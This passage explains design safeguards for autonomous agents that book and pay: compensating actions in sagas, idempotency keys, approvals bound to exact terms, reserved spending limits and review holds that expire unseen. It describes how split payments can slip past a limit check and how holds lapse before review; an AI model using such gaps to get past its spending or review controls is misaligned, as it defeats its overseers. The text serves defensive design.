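Instead of holding an action, an agent can take it at once and reverse its effects if something goes wrong. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a version of this for databases. A database often locks the records that a transaction uses until the transaction finishes, so one that runs for hours can block many others. They proposed dividing it into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and giving each step a compensating step, C. If the sequence fails after step j, the database runs

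T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. It compensates in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Compensation is often cheaper than a hold. If cancelling the flight and hotel costs $100 in fees, and the agent fails to get a car on one trip in 20, the average cost is $5 a trip. Holding both bookings for an hour while the agent looks for a car costs more if fares rise by an average of $8 in that time. The agent could do better than either by looking for the car first, as long as it can cancel the car for free.

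However, compensation doesn't restore the world to its earlier state. Other people can see and react to each step before the agent reverses it. If the agent books the hotel's last room and cancels an hour later, the hotel can sell the room again, but a traveller turned away in the meantime may have gone elsewhere.

No later action can compensate for a message that someone has read. Suppose an agent negotiating for a company sends the supplier the highest price the company is willing to pay. Asking the supplier to ignore the message would only confirm that the figure was genuine. The "undo send" button in many e-mail programs works because the program holds the message for some seconds before sending it.

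Compensation may also fail for lack of money. In the escrow protocol, a refund after capture is a compensating action, and a hotel that has spent its earnings may be unable to pay it. The draft's sample settings hold back 5% of each payment and release the rest after a week. If the hotel then withdraws that money and goes bankrupt, the reserve covers only one refund in 20, and the operator has to pay the others.

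Both methods depend on when the agent learns that something is wrong. A saga works well when a step fails visibly, such as when no cars are available. If the problem appears only when the guest arrives in September, the agent may no longer be able to cancel the flight.

### Duplicates, stale approvals and split payments

After a hold releases an action, the reply confirming it can get lost. Suppose an agent asks for 1,000 hotel confirmations, 1% of the requests time out, and half of those succeeded anyway. If the agent repeats every request that timed out, it books five rooms twice, at a cost of $1,500.

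The usual remedy is to give each action an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. If the system has already carried out an action with that key, it returns the first result instead of acting again. The key has to come from the task, so a payment might use the invoice number. If a language model creates a new key each time it plans the payment, the system will treat the second attempt as a new payment.

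Mohammadkhani and colleagues also require the operator to check the booking's status in the hotel's system before repeating a confirmation request that timed out. If the hotel has confirmed, the operator captures the payment. If the hotel has cancelled, the operator returns the money. If the room is still on hold, the operator may try again before the deadline. If the operator can't find out the status, it keeps checking until the deadline and then returns the money. The hotel may have confirmed in that last case, so the procedure prevents a double booking but can leave a hotel unpaid.

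An approval can also stay in force after the conditions it was based on have changed. The recheck on release catches changes in the world, but software should also check that the action is still the one the reviewer saw. In the escrow protocol, the offer's identifier is calculated from all its terms, including the price and the deadlines. If anyone changes a term after the buyer's agent signs, the identifier changes too and the escrow rejects the payment. Offers also expire quickly. An approval for an agent's action could likewise cover one exact action for a limited time.

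Splitting a large payment into small ones can get past a hold even when the company applies its limit to the running total, if that total leaves out payments that are still waiting. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a seller that has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit and receives a hundred requests for $1,000 offers at once. If the software checks each request against the $90,000 before recording any of them, all of them pass, and the total can reach $190,000.

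The proposed remedy is to reserve part of the limit when the operator issues an offer, checking the limit and reserving the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first ten offers then use up the remaining $10,000, and the software refuses the other ninety. A company can protect an agent's spending limit in the same way.

Abandoned offers can fill such a limit, which is one reason to let them expire quickly. By Little's law, if agents request 100 offers an hour for $1,000 each and abandon them all, offers that expire after six minutes reserve an average of $10,000. Offers that last an hour would reserve $100,000, the seller's whole limit. Reservations also don't limit the total of payments spread over time. An agent that pays one supplier $4,900 every day stays below a daily limit of $5,000, so the company needs a weekly or monthly limit too.

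### Holds that expire unseen

A hold can expire unseen because a reviewer is away or because actions arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose a reviewer can check 60 actions an hour, 80 arrive, and each hold lasts two hours. The queue grows by 20 actions an hour. After six hours it holds 120, or two hours of work, and from then on one action in four expires before the reviewer reaches it. Extending the hold to four hours only postpones this until the twelfth hour. To prevent it, the company has to add reviewers or make the trigger more selective.

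Warning a second person before a hold expires helps when the first is away, but not when both are overloaded. If only people can release a hold, its length should also be counted in working hours, as it is under the UK rule. Otherwise, a four-hour hold that starts at 16:00 on a Friday ends before anyone is back at work.

The software should record an expiry differently from a refusal. If an agent learns only that its payment didn't go through, it may submit the same payment again, which starts another hold that nobody sees. If it learns that the hold expired, it can ask for a reviewer or tell the person waiting for the money. The company can also use the record to check how well its hold works. If 40% of held payments expire unread and the default is to execute them, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors they see stops only 36% of the errors in held payments.
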